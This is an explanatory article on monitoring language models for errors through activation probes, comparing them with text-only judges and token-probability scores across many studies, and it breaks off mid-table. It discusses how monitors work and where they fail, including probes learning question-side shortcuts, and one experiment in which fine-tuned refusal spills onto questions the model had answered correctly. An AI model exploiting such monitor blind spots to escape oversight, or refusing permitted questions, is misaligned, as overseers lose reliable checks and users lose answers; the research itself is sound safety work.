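# Monitoring Language Models through Their Internal Activations: When It Catches Errors That Output Checks Miss

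## What a monitor can see: text, probabilities and activations

A large language model is a program that continues text. When it answers questions, it sometimes states false facts or writes code that fails its tests, and often the wording shows no sign of the error. A monitor is any procedure that gives each answer from a model, called the target model, an alarm score so that a person or another program can check the suspicious ones. Many monitors use only the text, while others use the model's activations, also known as hidden states, which are the vectors of numbers the model computes to produce each word. Researchers disagree about whether activations reveal errors that the text does not. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing how the target model gets from a question to an answer and how to judge a monitor.

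### From a question to an answer

Take the question "What is the capital of Connecticut?", an example from Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one. Current language models are mostly transformers, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe as a stack of layers that repeatedly update these vectors. Each layer does two things at each position in the text. Its attention block brings in information from that position and earlier ones, and its feed-forward block then transforms the vector at that position alone. The layer adds both results to the vector it received. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026)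 writes the update as

h_l = h_(l−1) + attention_l + feedforward_l

where h_l is the vector after layer l. There is one such vector for every layer and every token.

Somewhere in this stack, the model has to get from "Connecticut" to "Hartford". According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), feed-forward blocks in the lower layers build a vector at the subject's position that encodes many facts about the subject, and attention then extracts the requested fact. The roles of these components vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) attributes more of the recall in Qwen models to early attention layers than to feed-forward blocks.

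Suppose the text reads "The capital of Connecticut is". Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole text, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model takes the final layer's vector at that position, rescales it, and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This produces one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose these are 0.70 for "Hartford", 0.20 for "New" (as in New Haven) and 0.10 for "Bridgeport". The program draws one token from this distribution, or takes the most likely one, then appends it to the text and repeats the process.

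### What each step discards

Much of the information in a model's activations is lost by the time it writes a token. The small model in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) has 36 layers, each producing a vector of 2,560 numbers, for a total of 92,160 numbers per token. Only the last 2,560 feed directly into the next-token probabilities. The written token carries at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries. Someone who reads "Hartford" cannot tell whether the model gave it a probability of 0.70 and the runner-up 0.20, or 0.98 and 0.01.

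Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how information is lost during computation in models that take images as well as text. They showed each model a scene of coloured shapes and asked for a one-word answer to whether it contained a certain object. They trained simple classifiers to recover facts about the scene from different stages of the computation. For the model Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier using the best layer's activations recovered the colour of the object in question with an accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.12 for guessing. Accuracy was 0.84 using the 30 to 40 highest logits, but only 0.14 using the top two, which were in effect "yes" and "no". Information about the rest of the scene was lost earlier. Estimates of the number of other objects were off by an average of 0.60 using activations and 1.51 using the same 30 to 40 logits, compared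 with 2.00 for the baseline.

Activations can therefore hold information that never appears in the text. This does not show that they also register when an answer is wrong, since the colour of a sphere is not an error signal. Fedzechkina and colleagues also stress that such classifiers show what information is available in a vector, which may differ from what the model uses.

The text and the model's weights together determine the activations, so anyone who has both can recompute them. Activations therefore contain more than the text only in the sense that a reader without the weights can't work them out. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an account of research at the AI company Anthropic, gives a simple example. Asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku internally represented "Texas" and then wrote "Austin". If it had represented the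 wrong state, the reader would have seen a wrong city with no sign of the earlier mistake.

### Three levels of access

The data a monitor can use depends on who runs it. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting fluent but false output, sorts detectors by the access they need.

A black-box monitor has access only to text, but that text can include more than the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* lists an agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) among the things a monitor can be given. The obvious detector is a second language model that reads the question and the answer and judges whether the answer is right. This works on any model, including those available only through a company's interface. However, the judge is likely to accept a wrong answer, such as "New Haven", if it would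 have given the same answer.

A grey-box monitor also has the token probabilities, or scores computed from them. One such score is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across tokens. The distribution above (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) has an entropy of about 1.16 bits, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give 0.16. The monitor flags high entropy. But entropy doesn't depend on which token got the 0.98, so a model that puts it on "New" gets the same score as one that puts it on "Hartford". Many commercial interfaces also expose only the top 20 logits. When Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated that limit, the accuracy for colour fell from 0.85 to between 0.37 and 0.48.

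A white-box monitor reads the model's activations, which normally requires the model's weights or the cooperation of whoever has them. The standard detector is a linear probe. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the extra access to activations did not guarantee better detection.

### Training a probe

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) defines it, in slightly different notation, as

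p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is one activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, and the sigmoid maps the score w·h + b to a value p between 0 and 1. For example, if h = (2, −1), w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.3, the score is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and p is about 0.69. If the label is "this answer is wrong", p is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong.

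Training means finding the w and b that make p high on wrong answers and low on correct ones. The usual method, logistic regression, uses a penalty of −ln p when the answer was wrong and −ln(1 − p) when it was correct. In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if the answer was wrong and 1.17 if it was correct. Training does not change the target model.

Much of the work lies in labelling answers as correct or incorrect. Orgad and colleagues let the model answer freely, compared each answer with the known truth, mostly by automatic rules, and dropped refusals. Di Cicco ran the model's code against unit tests. For tasks as varied as summaries and tool use, Li and colleagues had another language model mark each response against reference answers, so any mistakes it made became errors in the labels. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs every question with one correct and one incorrect answer, so a probe gains nothing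 from recognising hard questions and has to respond to the answer. Without this pairing, when each question appears once with whatever the model wrote, a probe can score well on difficulty alone.

To choose which layer's activations to read, researchers commonly train a separate probe for each layer and keep the one that does best on a validation set. Orgad and colleagues found that middle to later layers often work best. Di Cicco tried only layers 29 to 36 and found hardly any difference among them.

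The choice of token can matter much more. Orgad and colleagues probed Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions and measured detection by AUROC (explained below), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They reached 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token the model wrote, and 0.85 at the token that completes the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence. On mathematics, the figures at the same three positions were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.92. Probing the answer token requires finding it first, which they did with another language model. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), by contrast, reports consistent trends across three token choices.

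These scores would mean little if they were measured on the training data. Di Cicco had 444 programming tasks and vectors of 2,560 numbers, and a linear probe with more weights than examples can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones. Only questions not used in training can show whether the probe learned a real pattern.

Choosing the layer by its score on the test questions is a subtler mistake that inflates the result. If 36 layers all have a true score of 0.80, with independent measurement noise of about 0.02 on each, the best will score about 0.84 by luck. Di Cicco therefore chose the layer using only the training tasks, tested once on the held-out fifth of the tasks, and repeated this over 50 random splits. The average AUROC was 0.881, using activations taken before the model had written any code.

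Even on a clean test, a probe can score well by relying on something trivial, such as prompt length. Length alone gave 0.657, so Di Cicco removed its linear effect from every entry of the vectors, and the probe still reached 0.842. This rules out length as the main explanation, at least for this one model, but it doesn't rule out other visible features that make a programming task hard.

### Scoring a monitor

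Suppose a monitor scores eight answers. The three wrong ones get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the five correct ones get 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

The monitor needs a threshold to decide which answers to flag. If it flags every answer that scores above 0.6, it catches two of the three errors (67% recall) and wrongly flags one of the five correct answers (a 20% false-positive rate). Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises recall to 100% but doubles the false-positive rate to 40%.

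AUROC sums up the trade-off without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. There are 3 × 5 = 15 ways to pair an error with a correct answer here, and the error scores higher in 12 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80.

The monitor's usefulness depends a good deal on how rare errors are. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the 0.6 threshold gives the same recall and false-positive rate as before, the monitor catches about 33 errors and raises 190 false alarms. Only about 15% of its alarms are then correct, even though the AUROC is still 0.80.

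AUROC does not measure calibration. A monitor is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a 70% chance of being wrong, about 70% are wrong, and the same holds for other probabilities. Halving all eight scores above would not change the AUROC, because their order would stay the same, but scores that were calibrated before would no longer be. Sending the worst tenth of answers to a human requires only a good ranking, so calibration matters mainly to people who want to act on a probability such as "a 5% risk of error".

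### Before the answer or after it

A monitor can predict an error before the model answers or detect it afterwards. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early paper from Anthropic, distinguishes the two. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer a question, estimated without reference to any particular answer. P(True) is the probability that a given answer is correct. The models predicted P(IK) well, but these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

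A probe that reads activations at the end of the question, before the model answers, can't tell which of the model's sampled answers are wrong. Suppose a model, sampling its answers at random, gets a question right six times out of ten. The activations at the end of the question are identical all ten times, so the probe must give all ten answers the same score. At best it can estimate the success rate, which *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) sets out to do with linear probes. That estimate is enough to send a hard question to a stronger model before the first model tries to answer it.

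A monitor can also flag likely errors before the model answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests a probe 48 tokens into the model's reasoning, on cases where the model has not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for surface features of the text. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the size of this gap is uncertain, with an interval from 0.129 to 0.365. However, a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text did about as well as the probe across questions.

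Results like these support three views of what activations are good for. One is that they contain signals of error that the output lacks, so a text-only monitor will miss mistakes that an activation monitor could catch. A rival view is that a capable outside reader can predict the target model's errors from the question and answer about as well as a monitor can from the model's activations. The third view is that activation monitors are useful mainly because they take little compute and can flag errors early, whether or not the text would eventually have revealed the same errors.

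## The case that activations reveal errors the answer hides

The argument that activations hold error signals missing from the output rests on three claims. First, as a model works on a question, it computes evidence about whether it will succeed, such as whether it recalled the fact or whether several answers are competing. Second, the answer may not reflect this evidence, so a guess and a well-remembered fact can sound equally confident. Third, a probe can read the evidence from the activations.

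Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave an early version of the argument. They reasoned that a model has to represent whether a statement is true in order to predict what comes next. For example, a remark that people used to believe this is more likely after "The sun orbits the Earth". They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, companies and chemical elements, and ran them through two models with about 7 billion parameters (weights) each. They then trained a small neural network to tell true sentences from false ones using the activations for five topics, and tested it on the sixth. At the best of five layers, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2, where guessing would give 50%. Asking OPT-6.7b whether the sentences were true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave 54%.

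The researchers had supplied those sentences. On 245 sentences that OPT wrote itself, the classifier's accuracy was at most 64%, or 71% after they used some of the labelled sentences to adjust its threshold. GPT-4, a much stronger model that saw only the text, reached 84%. The classifier is still used as a baseline, including in Li and colleagues' 2026 benchmark.

### Evidence about recall and competing answers

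On factual questions, probes seem to detect mainly whether the model recalled something, rather than whether it is right. To separate the two, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject. They measured this by blocking attention from the subject's tokens and recording how far the next-token probabilities shifted.

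A large shift meant the wrong answer came from something the model associates with the subject, as when it completes the Obama sentence with "Chicago". A small shift meant the model was more or less guessing, as when it names Portland as the birthplace of the obscure Brenda Johnston. The cut-off between large and small was the average shift for correct answers, so the false associations resemble correct recall partly because of how they were defined. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found the same resemblance when they disturbed other parts of the computation.

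For Llama, a probe on the last token's activations distinguished guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but it distinguished false associations from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.69. The probability of the answer token scored 0.86 and 0.49 on the same two comparisons. The probe therefore did best on the errors that token probabilities also reveal. On false associations, token probabilities performed at about chance, and the probe was better but still weak.

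How much this matters depends on the questions people ask. False associations made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on questions about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, because the model has more to associate with a famous name.

To look for signs of competing answers, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to predict the pattern from the activations for a single answer. Across four models, the probes identified questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. They did much worse on questions where a right and a wrong answer came up about equally often (0.61 to 0.68) or where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67).

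Both experiments support the claim that models compute evidence about their own success, but mostly for failures where the model has nothing to recall and its answers vary widely. The activations show these failures clearly but show little when the model has learned something false.

### How a right answer can go unwritten

Azaria and Mitchell give three reasons why a model might write a statement that its activations indicate is false. First, the model fixes each word before it generates the next. After writing "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false, though a true ending was possible. Second, a correct answer may have many wordings, which split its probability. If four correct wordings have a probability of 0.15 each and one wrong answer has 0.40, the wrong answer is the most likely single output, even though the correct wordings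 total 0.60. Third, a model that samples tokens at random will sometimes draw a bad one.

To test whether this happens in practice, Orgad and colleagues used their probe to choose among the 30 sampled answers. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of trivia question, including questions that Mistral-7b-instruct usually got wrong but occasionally got right. The probe often picked a right answer that the model did not produce more often than other answers.

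Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this observation into a definition. They take every pair made of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question, and define the model's knowledge, K, relative to some way of scoring answers:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations gives a higher K than any score computed from its token probabilities.

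One example from the study is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. The test used two correct candidates and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the candidates by probability put the correct answer higher in three pairs, and asking the model whether each candidate was true did so in five. A linear probe on the model's activations got all eight pairs right and ranked "Volvo Buses" first, though the model never gave that answer in 1,000 samples.

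But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, and the other candidates scored 0.08 or less. A monitor that flagged every answer scoring below 0.5 would have flagged all six. A probe can rank the possible answers to one question well without reliably identifying which of many answers to distrust, so a high K does not guarantee a good monitor.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated the comparison with three models on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe gave a higher K than the best of three probability-based scores for every combination of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model gave the right answer a probability below 0.01 and produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

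This hidden knowledge was hard to use. Taking the model's most likely word at each step gave an average accuracy of 21.2%. Choosing the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers gave 22.3%, and using the probe to choose among them gave 23.7%. The probe reached 32.0% only when the researchers themselves added the right answer to the candidates.

The probe also had the advantage of about 2,000 labelled training questions of the same kinds, while the probability-based scores had none. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) suggests that such training can matter. Its probes were more accurate than direct answers from two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on all three datasets. But after fine-tuning on correct question-answer pairs, GPT2-XL's direct answers were more accurate than the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two of the datasets and less accurate by 1.7 points on the third.

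Liu and colleagues also examined cases where the probe and the answer disagreed. Cases where the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right would suggest that the activations contained a correct answer missing from the output. These were common on only one of the three datasets, where the probe also made many errors. More often, either the model or the probe was uncertain. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, as it assigned near-even odds where the model assigned a high probability to a wrong answer. This is still useful to a monitor, which only has to raise doubt, but it is a weaker result than finding the correct answer in the activations.

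### Reading the signal with a probe

Orgad and colleagues make the most direct comparison between probes and the model's own probabilities. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors, both for the probe at the token that completes the answer and for the best of their other methods, which use logits or ask the model whether its answer is true. Winobias tests whether the model resolves pronouns by gender stereotype.

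| Model | Task | Probe | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Trivia | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Winobias | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Mathematics | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | Trivia | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | Winobias | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | Mathematics | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The probe wins everywhere, but for Llama the margin on trivia and mathematics is modest.

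Each of these probes was tested on the same task it was trained on. When Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one of ten datasets and tested them on another, most scores stayed above 0.5, but they counted a reversed prediction as a success. After they subtracted the score achievable from the logits alone, little or no advantage remained in most cases. The exceptions were mainly pairs of tasks that call on similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They concluded that models have several separate representations of truthfulness, and advised caution in deploying such detectors.

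Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They averaged the difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers over just 50 questions, then scored new answers along the resulting direction. These scores detected errors with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the answer's log-probability. In two small models, the directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were almost at right angles to each other, so an answer's score along one direction does almost nothing to predict its score along the others.

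The choice of comparison also mattered. When Armstrong and colleagues compared correct answers with no answer at all, they got a very consistent direction, but it mostly marked whether an answer was present. With Gemma-2-2B on multiple-choice science questions, using this direction to pick an answer was right 28% of the time, compared with 67% for the direction found by comparing correct and incorrect answers.

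### Predicting success before the answer

The best evidence for a signal that carries over between factual subjects comes from activations that precede the answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. Their probe needs no iterative training. It takes the average activation vector for questions the model got right, μ_right, and the average for those it got wrong, μ_wrong, and scores a new question by

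score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, with w = μ_right − μ_wrong

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The score measures how far the question lies towards the side of the questions the model got right.

They built the probe from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and chose the layer using a separate 10,000 questions from the same set. They then applied the probe unchanged to questions about which country a city is in, when a notable person was born and who won an Olympic event, as well as to simple sums and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

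They compared it with two methods that don't need activations. The first asks the model for its confidence as a percentage. The second is a text classifier that takes a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model and predicts whether the target model will answer correctly. They also trained this classifier on TriviaQA. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
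|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the text classifier was slightly ahead of the probe, and a more flexible version of it beat the probe for all six models. Predicting success on the kind of question both methods had trained on therefore didn't require activations. On the other factual sets, the probe generally did better. The text classifier had presumably learned which trivia topics each model finds hard, which didn't help much with cities or birth years, whereas the probe's performance dropped little or not at all on either. But for Qwen the text classifier was better on Olympic medals, and the largest model's stated confidence beat the probe on simple sums, 0.91 to 0.84.

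Nothing worked well on GSM8K, although the activations did hold some information about success there. A classifier built from GSM8K's own questions reached accuracies of 0.65 to 0.67, while the one built from trivia stayed at 0.50. The direction that separates familiar from unfamiliar facts seems to be the wrong one for predicting success on word problems. The activations may also contain less information about success on these problems, since it depends on steps the model has not yet taken when the question ends.

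Individual cases suggest that the score tracks familiarity. Questions to which some models replied "I don't know" had the lowest scores. Mistral's highest-scoring correct answers on birth years included those for Einstein and Darwin. But its answer for A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, also scored high and was wrong by ten years. This fits what Cheang and colleagues found. The probe detects that the model has something to recall about Milne, but not that the date is false.

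The probe's better transfer is evidence, but not proof, that it measures something about the target model. Hard questions tend to be hard for everyone, so an outside reader that tried to answer them might predict the failures better than a classifier working from a summary of the wording.

### Information that is present but not used

A successful probe shows only that the information can be decoded from the activations, not that the model uses it. This distinction matters little for monitoring but a great deal for the claim that a model "knows" it is wrong.

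Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions on which it had been guessing and to keep its correct answers. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. When they instead trained it to refuse questions it had answered from false associations, it refused only 33% of new ones. Training can thus make the output depend on a signal the model had not been using, but only if that signal is clear.

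*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studies errors in which the right answer is demonstrably available to the model. Each prompt assigns a word to a label ("KEY1 = [apple]") and later assigns another word to a second label ("KEY2 = [banana]"). Filler text follows each assignment, with the wrong word scattered through it, and the prompt ends by asking for KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got 20% of 800 such prompts right. In 64% of its errors, it gave a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates.

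The researchers trained a linear probe on half of the prompts to identify the correct word from the model's activations at the point where it answers, then tested the probe on the wrong-word errors in the other half. From the final layer's activation vector, the probe identified the correct word 73.9% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. The model's logits are computed from the same vector, but they ranked a different word higher.

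The probe's accuracy fell as the task got harder. With 512 tokens of filler, it was 39%. On a version that assigns several words to one label and asks for the first, it was 35% with 256 tokens of filler and 12% with 512. Accuracy also depended on the layer probed, and in the original setting it was only 8% for a middle layer.

Karim and colleagues looked for where the error arises by copying the output of single components from a run with harmless filler into a run with misleading filler. Late attention blocks tended to restore the correct word, and some of the last feed-forward blocks worked against it. No single component recovered more than about 36% of the lost margin between the correct word and its competitor. These results give causal evidence about where the model goes wrong, which a probe alone can't provide, but they don't show that the model uses the pattern the probe found.

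This result is hard to dispute as evidence that a model can hold the right answer and write a wrong one, but it has two limits as evidence for activation monitoring. The task is artificial, with one-word answers from a short list, and the probe had trained on hundreds of prompts of exactly the same form. More importantly, the correct word is in the prompt, so anyone who reads the question can find it without looking at the activations.

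## The case that an outside reader does as well

The rival view is that a capable outside reader could spot most errors, as in Karim and colleagues' task, and that a probe succeeds largely by detecting things that reader could also see. The most important of these is how hard the question is. Someone with no access to a model can guess that it will know the capital of Connecticut and probably won't know whom a minor nineteenth-century politician married.

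An outside reader that also sees the answer can do more. If it has learned that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford, it can reject "New Haven" regardless of what the model was computing. It can also look for hedges in the wording, or ask the model follow-up questions and use the replies to judge the answer.

There is also reason to expect activations to reveal less about correctness than about refusal. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that a model's activations must reflect a choice to refuse by the time it writes the first word, whereas the correctness of an answer also depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. With Qwen3-1.7B, a probe distinguished upcoming refusals from wrong answers with an accuracy 7.4 percentage points higher than the best classifier that saw only the question. The margin was 2.4 points for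 distinguishing right answers from the rest.

### How much the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to measure how much of a probe's score comes from the question. They treat the activations just before the answer as a mixture of question-side and model-side information. Question-side information, such as the topic and the format, is the same for every model. Model-side information is specific to the model being probed and includes whether it has learned the fact. A probe can score well using question-side information alone, and they describe several shortcuts that let it do so.

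On ParaRel, a set of factual prompts in 31 subject areas, Llama-3-8B tended to get either nearly all or nearly none of the prompts right, depending on the area. A probe can therefore predict most failures from the subject area alone, without using any information about the individual fact.

Accuracy also varies with the format of the question. On the Mintaka question set, the same model correctly answered 73% of yes/no questions, where a guess is right half the time, and 40% of questions that ask for a number.

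Faulty labels create a third shortcut. ParaRel lists Daniel Bernoulli's field as physics, so the answer "mathematics" counts as an error, although he worked in both. A probe that learns to expect errors on every question about someone's field then scores higher for detecting a flaw in the dataset.

Nobody can list all such shortcuts, so Seo and colleagues estimate their combined effect. They take a sentence encoder, a small model that turns a sentence into a vector, with only 22.7 million parameters. It captures topic and format well but knows few facts. They then train a classifier on its vectors to predict whether Llama will answer correctly. The classifier's score is the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE, and they subtract it from the probe's score:

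AQE = A(φ′(s′))

model-side contribution ≈ A(φ(s)) − AQE

Here s is Llama's activation vector for a question, and φ is the probe that reads it. The encoder's vector for the same question is s′, and the classifier that reads it is φ′. A is a performance measure such as AUROC. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3-8B. HotpotQA and Mintaka consist of short factual questions, while Explain asks for an explanation of a named person or thing. The second row for each dataset gives results after removing some of the shortcuts, by dropping easily guessed formats, testing on topics absent from training, or both.

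| Test questions | Question only (AQE) | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA, no two-way choices | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.18 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, no yes/no or number questions, new topics | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.11 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.15 |
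| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.07 |

On the original ParaRel, the question alone accounts for 84% of the probe's improvement over guessing (0.326 out of 0.388). On new topics it accounts for 37%, but the probe is much worse there. An AUROC of 0.89 on a standard dataset can thus be a very misleading guide to how a probe will do elsewhere.

The obvious reply to Seo and colleagues is that the probe still leads in every row, but it is less clear how much of that lead comes from the model. The subtraction assumes that the two contributions add up, but AUROC gains aren't additive, and a rise from 0.55 to 0.73 is not equivalent to a rise from 0.70 to 0.88. The encoder is also a weak reader. It can recognise a question about a marriage but probably can't tell a famous couple from an obscure one, so some of the difference may be question difficulty that a better reader would detect.

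There is also an error in the other direction, because the classifier learns from Llama's record which topics Llama often gets wrong. Its score therefore includes some information about the model. That information is useful for a monitor as long as new questions come from the same topics.

Seo and colleagues also tried a method that needs only token probabilities. They told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities for the first token. On new topics, this method beat the probe on ParaRel (0.731 to 0.703) and the filtered Mintaka (0.755 to 0.728) but lost on Explain (0.623 to 0.686). The probe had far more information, but also more opportunity to learn shortcuts that failed on new topics.

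Kazei's results on larger datasets are a stronger reply. Kazei compared probes that read activations at the last token of the prompt with classifiers given only the question, the simplest of which uses just its words. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B was 24.9 points more accurate than the best of these classifiers, on samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The margin was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B, so model size doesn't explain Llama's larger margin. On TriviaQA, Llama's margin was about 21 points, more than twice Qwen's.

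Question difficulty alone does not easily explain this. Every model's activations encode the question, so a probe that only recognised hard questions should have done nearly as well on Qwen, unless Llama's failures are easier to predict. Kazei suggests a possible cause in Llama 3's training, which included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly.

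But a classifier given only a question's words is a weak substitute for a capable reader. On Kazei's own test set, one competing classifier also received a label for whether the fact was well known, obscure or too recent for the model to have learned. The probe's lead over that classifier in predicting correctness fell to a few points for all three models tested, including Llama. A rough human judgement of difficulty seems to replace much of what the probe provides.

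### Tests that contain the answer

Some published scores have a cruder problem, which is that the model being tested didn't write the answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, mostly using Llama-3.3-70B. Four of the datasets supply a correct answer and a false one in advance, and both appear in the prompt. In HaluEval, one of the most widely used, ChatGPT wrote the false answers, which tend to differ from the correct ones in wording.

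Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control that measures only how similar the false answer's wording is to the reference answer's. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Their probe, which reads how activations change between layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but 0.62 when Llama wrote its own answers to the same kind of question.

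This is good evidence against the benchmark but weak evidence that an outside reader does as well. The control compares the false answer with the reference answer, and anyone who had the reference answer would not need a monitor.

In defense of probes, some also work when the test does not supply the answers. On HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu class as a set of freely written answers, a version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier averaged 0.879 across twelve models, while a black-box method that samples ten answers and looks for contradictions averaged 0.557. However, the paper gives two scores for the wording control on HaluBench, 0.77 in one place and about 0.50 in another. For Llama, the probe's lead over the control is therefore either 0.14 or about 0.41, and the smaller lead would mean that activations add much less to what the wording alone provides.

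Almost no method worked on the sixth dataset, RAGTruth, where the model has to answer from documents in its prompt. The same classifier scored 0.46, and asking Llama whether its own answer was true scored 0.55. According to the paper's text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but its results include a score of 0.78 for a method that measures how much activations vary across ten sampled answers. If that figure is right, activations carry a usable signal on this dataset, but using it requires generating extra answers.

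### Predicting another model's errors

Sentence encoders and word counts can show that a benchmark is easy to exploit, but the claim about capable readers has to be tested with capable readers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They had Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and used another language model to grade the responses. They then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 graded examples to predict its own correctness and the other's. If a model has special access to its own knowledge, it should predict its own correctness better than the other model does.

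In one version of the test, the predictor saw only the question. Llama predicted its own correctness with an accuracy of 77.6%, and Qwen predicted Llama's with an accuracy of 78.2%. These two figures are less informative than they look. Llama got 78.3% of MMLU right, so a predictor that always said "correct" would have done just as well. AUROC avoids this problem:

| Predictor | Target model | Question only | Question and answer |
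|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

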